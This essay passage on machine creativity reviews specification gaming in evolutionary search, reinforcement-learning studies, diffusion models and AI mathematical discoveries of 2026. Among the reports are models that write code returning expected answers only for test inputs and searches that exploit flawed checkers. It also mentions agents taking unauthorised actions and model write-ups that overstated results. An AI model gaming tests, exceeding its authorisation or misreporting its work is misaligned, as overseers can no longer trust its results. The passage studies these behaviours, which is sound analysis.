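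Feldt's brakes exploited a bug, an arithmetic error in the simulator that gave them a high score. They also defeated his purpose, so bug exploitation and specification gaming can overlap. On a real carrier, the force would have destroyed the aircraft. Trying a solution somewhere that does not have the bug is therefore a practical way to recognise many bug exploits.

Elbow walking was an invention because it did what the team had asked, within the simulated physics they had intended, in a way they had believed impossible.

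Two other cases in the collection are harder to classify than these, because almost the same trick appears in both. In one experiment, networks had to learn which objects were safe to eat, and the researchers changed the answers every generation so that the networks could not inherit them. But the researchers always presented food and poison alternately, so the winning networks ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last been right. In the other experiment, simulated organisms followed a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They could not sense the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take one step too many. But one organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end.

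Both solutions relied on a regularity in the experiment instead of the information the task seemed to require. Lehman and colleagues class the alternating networks as a failure of the score and the step counter as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. This is reasonable if the first team wanted to study learning and the second wanted organisms that completed the trail without a mistake. But a fixed count works only for a trail of that length. A researcher who wanted organisms that could follow any trail would have called the step counter a cheat and varied the trail's length, just as the first team fixed its problem by shuffling the food and the poison.

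The computer performs the same operations whether it finds a loophole or an invention. It changes candidates, scores them and copies the best. But the search procedure does affect how likely each is to turn up. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved wheeled robots to drive towards a light, expecting a well-known design that steers with small corrections. Many of their robots spun their way to the light instead. The settings that produced spinning took up a very large part of the search space, while those for the expected design took up a tiny part. Lehman and colleagues note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task, which would make loopholes easier to find for the same reason. Watson and Ficici were lucky that spinning also coped better with high speeds and with differences between individual robots.

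The difference between an invention and a cheat is partly a matter of fact, not only of people's approval. Once somebody has decided that a program should sort numbers, it either sorts them or it doesn't, and approval would not make an empty list useful. But people choose the purpose, and they often have not fully worked it out. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. Nobody had thought to forbid this, because no physicist would have suggested it. After the physicists corrected the model, the search violated another law of physics, and the physicists gave up the collaboration.

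A player who exploits a bug can still be playing the game as it was actually programmed. An evolutionary search on the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that kept the first level running and kept adding points, which raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers had not known about the bug. This result would delight someone who wanted the highest score, but anyone who wanted the program to learn the intended game would discard it.

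Bug exploits are important evidence for premise 2, that nobody can list in advance what these systems will find. AlphaGo's makers knew that every move would be legal, but Feldt's list of possible outcomes would have contained ways of braking and no arithmetic overflows. Thompson thought he was searching arrangements of connected components, but his chip also used components that were not connected. In both cases, the search covered more possibilities than the designer had in mind, so even a complete list of the kinds of thing he meant it to cover would have missed what it found. Both cases therefore provide better support than any board game could for the strong reading of the premise, that nobody can name even the kinds of thing a system will find. This support is limited because both searches still produced only what they were set up to produce, a braking program and a circuit.

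### Evolutionary search with language models

The random changes in step 5 were a weakness of the older programs, because most random changes to working code break it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model, Gemini, to propose the changes. The rest of the procedure is much the same. An automatic evaluator scores each new program, and evolution continues from those that score well. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists applications including data-centre scheduling, circuits for hardware accelerators and matrix multiplication.

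*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) uses a geometry problem to explain how AlphaEvolve works. A function proposes positions for the centres of some circles, and a fixed checker rejects malformed answers, calculates the radius and returns it as the score. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites the function to increase the radius. Nothing in the loop depends on geometry, so a mathematician can switch problems by writing a new checker. In the combinatorics experiments, the system found explicit constructions but proved no theorems. The mathematicians designed scores that reflected the mathematics they intended, then turned the constructions into conjectures and proofs.

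Writing such a score is as hard as it was for Krcah. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up without finding a genuine solution. Some of these flaws came from checking a condition only at separate points when it was supposed to hold everywhere. Suppose a function has to be positive for every number, but the checker tries only whole numbers. The function (x − 0.4)(x − 0.6) passes, since it equals 0.24 at both 0 and 1 and is larger at every other whole number. But at 0.5 it equals −0.01. A person might never think of submitting this function, but a search that gains points from such functions will tend to find them. Other flaws came from using a cheap and unreliable language model as part of the evaluator.

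The problem with GenProg's tests has recurred with language models that write software. A model trained to pass tests sometimes writes code that checks for the test inputs and returns the expected answers, but fails on any other input. Testing the code on new inputs exposes this, for the same reason that shuffling the food exposed the alternating networks.

A formal proof leaves much less room for cheating. If a reliable program checks every step, a proof that passes establishes exactly the statement the program was given, and the remaining risk is that this statement differs from what the mathematician meant. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* describes this idea of knowledge as constructing an object that a verifier accepts, and adds that it is available only in fields with such verifiers. Most office work has no comparable verifier. In 2026 AI companies disclosed incidents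 in which agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, took unauthorised actions during ordinary assignments. Somebody who knows what the work was for usually has to examine it to decide whether an agent has found a clever solution or a loophole.

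## Whether trained models go beyond their data

An evolutionary search can end up far from its starting point because it changes candidates at random and keeps whatever scores well. But developers first train language models and image generators to imitate existing text or pictures. Many people therefore doubt that premise 1 (that learning systems find new and valuable things) applies to these models.

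### The interpolation objection

One objection to calling machine learning systems creative is that a model fitted to past examples can fill the gaps between them but cannot reliably go beyond them, so nothing it produces is new in a way that matters. Estimating a value between known ones is called interpolation. If a child was 100 cm tall at four and 112 cm at six, a straight line gives a sensible 106 cm at five, but continuing the line to age thirty gives an implausible 256 cm.

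As part of their case in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) argue that the novelty in a language model's output is accidental. A model would get the best possible score on its training objective by memorising the training text perfectly. It has too few weights to do that, so it compresses the text, and the compressed version also covers sentences that nobody wrote. Budd and Scarfe point out that someone who tried to write out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory and failed would technically have written a new book.

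Budd and Scarfe think real creativity requires an understanding of how an idea developed and how its parts work. Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures generated by neural networks by repeatedly choosing among variants. One of these networks drew a skull, and changing single weights in it could open the mouth or make an eye wink. When researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the finished skull, the picture was almost identical, but the new network's weights didn't correspond to parts of a face. Budd and Scarfe believe that language models resemble the copying network. They make an exception for AlphaZero, which had no human games to recombine, and they give AlphaEvolve more credit than a language model on its own because it works with an external evaluator.

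They also cite the Creativity Index, a measure of how easily someone could reassemble a text from snippets of existing writing. Professional authors and historical figures scored consistently better than ChatGPT, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 Chat. The index measures phrasing, though, and a proof can be new even if every phrase in it is standard. In January 2026 Budd and Scarfe quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's view that reasoning models had given mathematicians nothing profound, but AI systems solved a series of famous open problems later that year.

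The white paper introduced in van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning* accepts that AI models can recombine ideas and search deeply for solutions to a defined problem. It argues, more narrowly, that they struggle to revise the problem itself because of their training objectives. The lab's companion paper, *From Phenomena to Problems*, adds that reinforcement learning assumes a reward and an environment, and that even agents generally treat their task as fixed.

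If this is right, it limits transformation but does not affect premise 1, because a system that never questions the task "reduce this company's tax bill" can still find many ways to do it.

### What "between the examples" could mean

If each example is a single number, a new one lies between the old ones unless it is the largest or smallest so far. After 100 examples drawn at random from the same source, the chance that the next one falls within their range is 99/101, or about 98 per cent. If each example instead consists of 1,000 unrelated numbers, the chance that a new one falls within the range on every number is (99/101)^1000, or about two in a billion. The chance that it is a blend of the old examples is even lower, since an example can fall within every range without being a blend.

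Neighbouring pixels in a real picture are closely related, so a new picture is more likely to lie between a model's examples than a set of unrelated numbers would be. But even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. The objection is often false if taken literally, because models regularly handle new cases that are not between their examples in this sense.

Whether a new picture lies between the training examples also depends on how one describes them. Two training pictures might be black except for a white bar, at the left edge in one and at the right edge in the other. Every blend of their pixels is black in the middle, so a picture with a single bar in the middle does not lie between them. But if one describes each picture by the position of its bar, the new picture is exactly halfway between them. A neural network develops its own descriptions during training, and nobody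 chooses them in advance.

Defenders of the objection can reply with a looser claim, that every output combines features the model has already learned. This may well be true, but William Harvey also combined things he had already learned when he compared the heart to a pump. To be informative, the claim has to specify the features and how a model can combine them. Researchers have done this for one family of image generators.

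### How an image model makes new pictures

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To train one, developers add noise to real pictures, and a network learns in which direction to change each pixel to make the picture more probable. Researchers call this direction the score. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) start from the puzzling fact that a network could produce only its training pictures if it learned the score perfectly.

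For a perfect learner, the score is a weighted sum over all the training pictures:

score = Σ W × (a − x) / v

Here x is the noisy picture, a is a training picture faded to match the current stage, v is the amount of noise at that stage, and W is the probability that x began as that training picture. Each training picture therefore pulls x towards itself, and the one x most probably began as pulls hardest.

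Suppose a model has only two training pictures, each with nine pixels, one all white and one all black. White counts as +1 and black as −1. At the stage where half of the variance is noise, the odds that a noisy picture began as the white one are e^(2.83 × S) to 1, where S is the sum of its pixels. If the pixels average 0.1, S is 0.9 and the odds are about 13 to 1, so denoising pulls the picture mostly towards white. If that raises the average to 0.2, the odds at the same noise level are about 160 to 1, and the pull towards white gets stronger. The process ends with an all-white picture, which is a copy of a training example.

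Real diffusion models often produce pictures unlike any in their training data, so they must be failing to learn the perfect score. Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two properties of convolutional networks, which process a picture by applying the same small filters everywhere:

- **Locality**: the change to a pixel depends only on a window of pixels around it.
- **Equivariance**: the network treats all positions alike, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

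The best possible network with equivariance alone could produce only shifted copies of its training pictures. One with locality alone could combine patches from different pictures, but it would have to keep each patch in its original position. A network with both properties can put a patch from anywhere in one picture next to a patch from anywhere in another. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

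The black and white example shows how many mosaics can come from two plain pictures. If the pictures are 32 pixels wide with edges that wrap around, and each pixel has a three-by-three window, one region can drift towards white while another drifts towards black. In the finished picture, every pixel is black or white and matches the majority in its own window. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. Dividing the picture into 16 two-pixel columns and giving each column either colour therefore makes 2^16 = 65,536 pictures. The condition also allows patterns other than stripes.

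Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network and four sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They had to measure only the size of the window in the trained networks, which shrinks as a picture takes shape. They then gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the pictures they produced. The median agreement (r², where 1 is a perfect match) was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the images, though for one network's faces they had to use the version of the theory without equivariance.

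The theory also explains why the networks trained on clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, a familiar kind of mistake. The formula produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in the process the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture may turn into a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another, violating the theory's assumption of locality. On 100 pictures from one such model, the unmodified theory's median r² fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for a theory of pure memorisation. The model often seemed to form a recognisable object from parts of the mosaic that the theory predicted. Nobody can yet derive this step from the theory, which also does not cover the large systems that generate pictures from written descriptions.

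Budd and Scarfe are right that these networks' novelty comes from missing the training objective and that the pictures consist of old pieces. But calling the novelty accidental suggests that it has no pattern, when two known properties of the network explain most of it. The number of possible mosaics is far too large for anyone to survey, as premise 1 requires. It is less certain that the mosaics are valuable, because the mechanism that produces a new shirt also produces a shirt with three arms.

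### Counting tries

After a language model has learned to imitate text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Reinforcement learning moved AlphaGo's play away from human practice, but researchers disagree about whether it has a comparable effect on language models.

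Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this stage. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the chance of success on each try is p and the tries are independent, the chance of solving a problem is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try has a 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99.4 per cent, chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. A test with one try per problem would miss this ability almost completely.

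Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model on one measure and harm it on the other. The table gives an invented example with two problems.

| | Chance per try, problem A | Chance per try, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, with 128 tries at each problem, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version. During one training run, success on the first try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once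 in 256 tries fell.

With so many tries, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that the original model had solved on fewer than 5 per cent of its tries. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. In a check on only two problems, the original model also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers. They concluded that the training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, and does not add new kinds of reasoning.

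Distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions from a stronger one, extended the range of problems the models could solve. They could therefore learn more than they had through reinforcement learning.

### Why a problem that always fails teaches nothing

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain one cause of the limit. In a common form of the training, a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.

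If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every solution scores 0. The hardest problems, which most require a new idea, then have no effect on the model's weights.

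Cai and colleagues got around this by training models in three rounds. In each round, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, had it imitate a teacher's solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning to a wider set of problems. Across five models, pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 percentage points above the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ideas may have come from the teacher, so the result does not show that a model can get past its limit alone. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) mentions that models have also learned from problems they never solved at first when the reward was fine-grained enough, presumably because a failed attempt could then earn some reward.

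### More training and more tries

Researchers at NVIDIA reached a different conclusion using ProRL, a method that continues reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. They argued that models fail to gain new abilities mainly in fields where they were already well trained, and that longer training can greatly extend their reasoning in other fields.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Invisible Leash?* with at least 1,024 tries per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL's model solved 48 that the original model never did, but failed on 175 that the original solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, it answered 96 per cent of the questions on the first try, compared with 12 per cent for the original, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 tries. On a leg-counting task, ProRL's model led by 28 to 4 per cent with one try but trailed by 30 to 40 per cent with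 1,024. In three other tasks, however, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of tries reported. So reinforcement learning can add solutions, although in these tests it removed more than it added.

Some of the same researchers then asked whether the problem was too little exploration during training. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and raised the number of attempted solutions per problem from 16 to 512, and the model began to improve again. This may be because training can reinforce a solution only if it turns up, and more attempts make rare solutions more likely to do so. By the pass@k formula, a solution that a model finds once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6 per cent chance of turning up among 16 attempts and a 40 per cent chance among 512. Liu and colleagues conclude that some apparent limits of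 reinforcement learning come from how people have set it up.

### Choosing and combining strategies

Nobody can be sure which strategies a model trained on much of the internet had before reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, therefore invented an arithmetic task in which arbitrary symbols replace the numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of several operations on a starting number, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They taught some copies of a small model to reason forwards from the start, others to reason backwards from the result, and others to do either at random.

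After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the copies that had learned both strategies used the right one for each problem and scored at least 95 per cent. Copies that had learned only forward reasoning levelled off at about 60 per cent, and those that had learned only backward reasoning at about 50 per cent. Reinforcement learning made the learned strategies more accurate, but no copy acquired a new one.

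A new combination of old skills might still count as a new ability, but results differ on whether models can learn to combine skills this way. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate mathematical skills but in almost every case failed on problems that required two of them together. Their accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new strategy. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, got a better result with a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on, using arrangements of operations they had not seen.

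The training problems seem to matter a great deal. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. On a test that chained three problems together, a model with four billion weights trained this way scored 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. Teaching a model the basic skills first, then using reinforcement learning to train it to combine them, also helps. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), this worked better on unfamiliar problems than training a model to imitate solutions to combined problems, though imitation worked better on problems closer to the training examples.

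### A few decisive words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a model's writing has to change for it to improve. They gave a model with four billion weights 120 problems from a competition for strong school students. It solved 10 per cent on the first try before reinforcement learning and 19.3 per cent afterwards. They then had the original model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's most probable next piece of text wherever it differed from the original model's. They did this at about 4 per cent of positions, and the mixed system solved 18.4 per cent of the problems, achieving nine tenths of the gain from reinforcement learning.

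Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2 per cent. The mixed system also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 tries, it solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with the trained model's 61.4 per cent.

Reinforcement learning changes more than the number of inserted words suggests, because each inserted word alters what the original model writes next. The mixed system's solutions were nearly twice as long as the original's. Similarly, a chess player who takes a grandmaster's advice on two moves out of fifty may win a game they would otherwise have lost.

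This fits Wiggins's framework fairly well. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero. In principle, then, every solution was available before reinforcement learning, just as move 37 was available to every Go player. The training changes T, the system's way of getting to solutions. "New ability" has to mean something the system can now do in a realistic number of tries. A solution whose chance rises from one in a billion to one in two is effectively new to the people it affects.

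The experiments so far suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning makes language models more reliable much more often than it gives them new strategies. But these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and problems with known answers, so they are weak evidence about much larger systems working for days on a question that nobody has answered.

### Variety

A model may be able to produce new things and still produce much the same thing every time. In *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed small tasks in which a computer can check whether a model's answers copy the training data or repeat each other. In one, a model learns which items in a made-up family tree share a parent and has to name new pairs of siblings and their parent. An answer counts if it is correct, was not in the training data and does not repeat another answer.

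Models trained in the usual way, to predict one piece of text at a time, did poorly on this measure. Naming two siblings is easier after choosing their parent, but the training examples listed the parent last. The model could therefore predict the parent from the siblings it had already seen, without learning to plan. Training models to predict several pieces at once led to more original answers, as did putting a random string in front of each prompt during training.

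Sameness across models is harder for a user to notice. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and compared the answers of many language models. When 25 models each gave 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver, so switching to another company's model would not have helped a user much in getting a different metaphor.

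Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, attributes such sameness to several stages of a model's development and use. Training favours common sequences of words. Later training on people's preferences tends to favour what most raters like, and cautious settings for picking the next word remove more variety. People then accept fluent answers without looking for alternatives. Ghafouri also suggests that standard forms could eventually help people combine ideas from different fields, if they treat the output as raw material. The paper offers a framework with predictions that still need testing, and this recovery of variety may never happen.

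In theory, training can avoid this narrowing. Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, propose a training objective that accounts for variety as well as correctness. They prove that, under mild conditions, training with this objective leads to a stable and diverse mix of solutions.

Sameness makes premise 2 less plausible in one respect, because a regulator who samples a few popular models can see much of what users will get. But it also means that a mistake or loophole in one model's output is likely to appear in the output of others. The ten thousand firms with the same tax loophole might not even need to use the same model.

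### Research ideas before and after the work

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research proposals, and others judged these alongside a language model's proposals without knowing which were which. On a scale of 1 to 10, the judges gave the model's ideas an average of 5.6 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.8. They rated the model's ideas slightly lower for feasibility. Of 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

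*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared ideas from experts and from a model after 43 researchers had carried them out. The ideas were assigned at random, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Between proposal and finished paper, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's ideas lost the lead they had held as proposals, and on many measures the experts' ideas scored higher.

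The reviewers had at first overestimated the model's ideas, so asking people to rate proposals that no one has carried out may be an unreliable way to measure creativity. The study is weaker evidence about the best idea a model can produce, because 43 projects are too few to include many rare successes.

Si and a larger group later had computers automatically carry out a model's ideas for training methods (*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 2026). An evolutionary search guided by the results found methods better than the standard ones it started from. Reinforcement learning on the same results raised the average score of the ideas but not the best score, because the model settled on simple ideas that reliably worked.

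## What AI discoveries in 2026 show about creativity

During 2026, AI systems much larger than the models in most of these experiments answered many questions that nobody had answered before. To judge how creative the systems were, readers need to know what people contributed: who posed the question, who steered the work, where the main idea came from and how anyone knows the answer is right. Four of the results differ widely on these points.

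### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours and each pair contains two points. A large, finer grid, in which one unit is √65 times the spacing, gives about 8n. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², nearly every point in it has 16 others exactly one unit away. Erdős showed that refining the grid further as n grows makes the number of pairs grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n, and he conjectured that no arrangement would do much better.

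In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Because this value is so small, the guaranteed number of pairs exceeds the 2n pairs in a plain grid only when n is above about 3 × 10^21, so drawing points and counting pairs would have been unlikely to reveal the counterexample.

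The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced this number system with more complicated ones whose extra symmetries produce many more unit distances. Specialists in algebraic number theory, which studies such systems, already knew the theorems that guarantee suitable ones exist, but had not expected these theorems to matter for points on a plane.

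People posed this question and chose to give it to the model as one of a collection of Erdős's problems, but they seem to have done little steering after that. The model was general-purpose, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the prompt as "a straightforward query to a chatbot". Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers observed that the model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, but thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

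### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. If this is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula's error there would be at most about a million.

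Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 after months of work with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. Among other suggestions, Claude proposed studying the primes up to X with a chain of about √X theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with an argument that OpenAI had just announced, so the work drew partly on another company's AI result. Quanta Magazine judged that this proof, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have needed the expertise of the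 person guiding the model.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out the argument in three stages:

1. Number theory gives an upper limit on a certain weighted sum over the primes, throughout stretches of the number line as far out as one likes. The theta lifts belong to this stage, which contains most of the difficulty.
2. A zero to the right of the line would leave a trace in the sum that is incompatible with this limit, so there are none there.
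3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

Alpöge published the proof without an accompanying paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Other mathematicians verified it within a day. They had to settle four points, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof. One of these checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof, according to Sutherland's *Verification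 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### A faster algorithm and a broken signature scheme

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that will join a group of towns. A textbook method sorts the links by length, then goes through them from shortest to longest, adding each one that joins points not yet connected. Sorting a million links takes roughly 20 million comparisons, and the number per link rises as the network grows. A linear-time algorithm takes a fixed number of steps per link. Since 1995, computer scientists had known of an algorithm that achieved this on average by making random choices, but they had no proof that any algorithm could do it without randomness.

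On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such an algorithm, with a proof, answering a decades-old question. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the work, and in this case the people who checked the answer also understood it.

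The new result may also settle how fast an older method is. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method and proved that, up to a constant factor, no method that only compares costs and makes no random choices can be faster. They could not work out how fast their method was. If the new algorithm only compares costs, theirs also runs in linear time.

HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from its supposed sender. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had examined it for two years before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, as Anthropic (2026) reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's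 work, so cutting 128 bits to 64 would divide that work by about 18 billion billion. The model took 60 hours to find the attack, and its usage cost about $100,000.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. This was easy because nobody had deployed it. The attack was valuable in the sense of being good of its kind, and it would have been just as ingenious if a criminal had found it and kept it secret.

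### How many problems, and of what kind

Four striking results could be lucky exceptions, but *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives a broader picture. It ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year produced four. Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is. Still, the ranking is evidence against the suspicion that AI companies have been solving obscure problems that nobody had seriously tried.

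Counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI results in two counts, which weakens the suspicion that AI systems mainly find counterexamples. The suspicion arises because a single object that violates a general claim is enough to refute it, and a search like AlphaEvolve's can look for such objects without any theory of why they exist. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples, or 21 per cent, in a batch of 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Most of the other results in that batch proved or disproved a general statement by a general argument.

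OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model for the October batch, so it got results on roughly 9 per cent of them. Leech and colleagues report that 63 per cent of these results were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. It has not been solved yet, since OpenAI's model made no headway on about nine in ten of the problems it was given.

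Some mathematicians recognised their own methods in the October results. Roman Sauer had several times got surprising results by replacing a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reported finding this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative". The model's contribution was finding that his trick would work on both problems.

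### Creativity or ease of checking

Other studies that year found evidence that AI systems are poor at research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reported a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

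Three research questions are very few. A system with a 9 per cent chance of success on each, the rate OpenAI's model achieved on its 4,000 problems, would fail on all three about three times out of four. But this comparison favours the models, because a person had already solved Epoch's problem and nobody had solved any of OpenAI's.

One explanation for the contrast is that AI systems do well wherever a computer can check the answer. Mowshowitz quotes a version of this from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But you can also test a training method, by training a model with it and measuring how well the model does.

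The difference may come from how quickly and reliably ideas can be tested. An experiment in machine learning can take hours and gives a slightly unreliable result. Lean can reject a faulty step in a proof almost immediately, so a system can try thousands of bad ideas before finding a good one. Developers can also use such fast, reliable checks as rewards in reinforcement learning, which gives models far more practice at proofs than at inventing training methods.

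Checking can't be the whole explanation either. Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not whether it is worth taking, and almost all valid steps lead nowhere interesting. To prove the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude had to choose a promising route long before they had a finished argument to check. The decision to look for unit distances in algebraic number theory also had to be made long before there was a finished argument.

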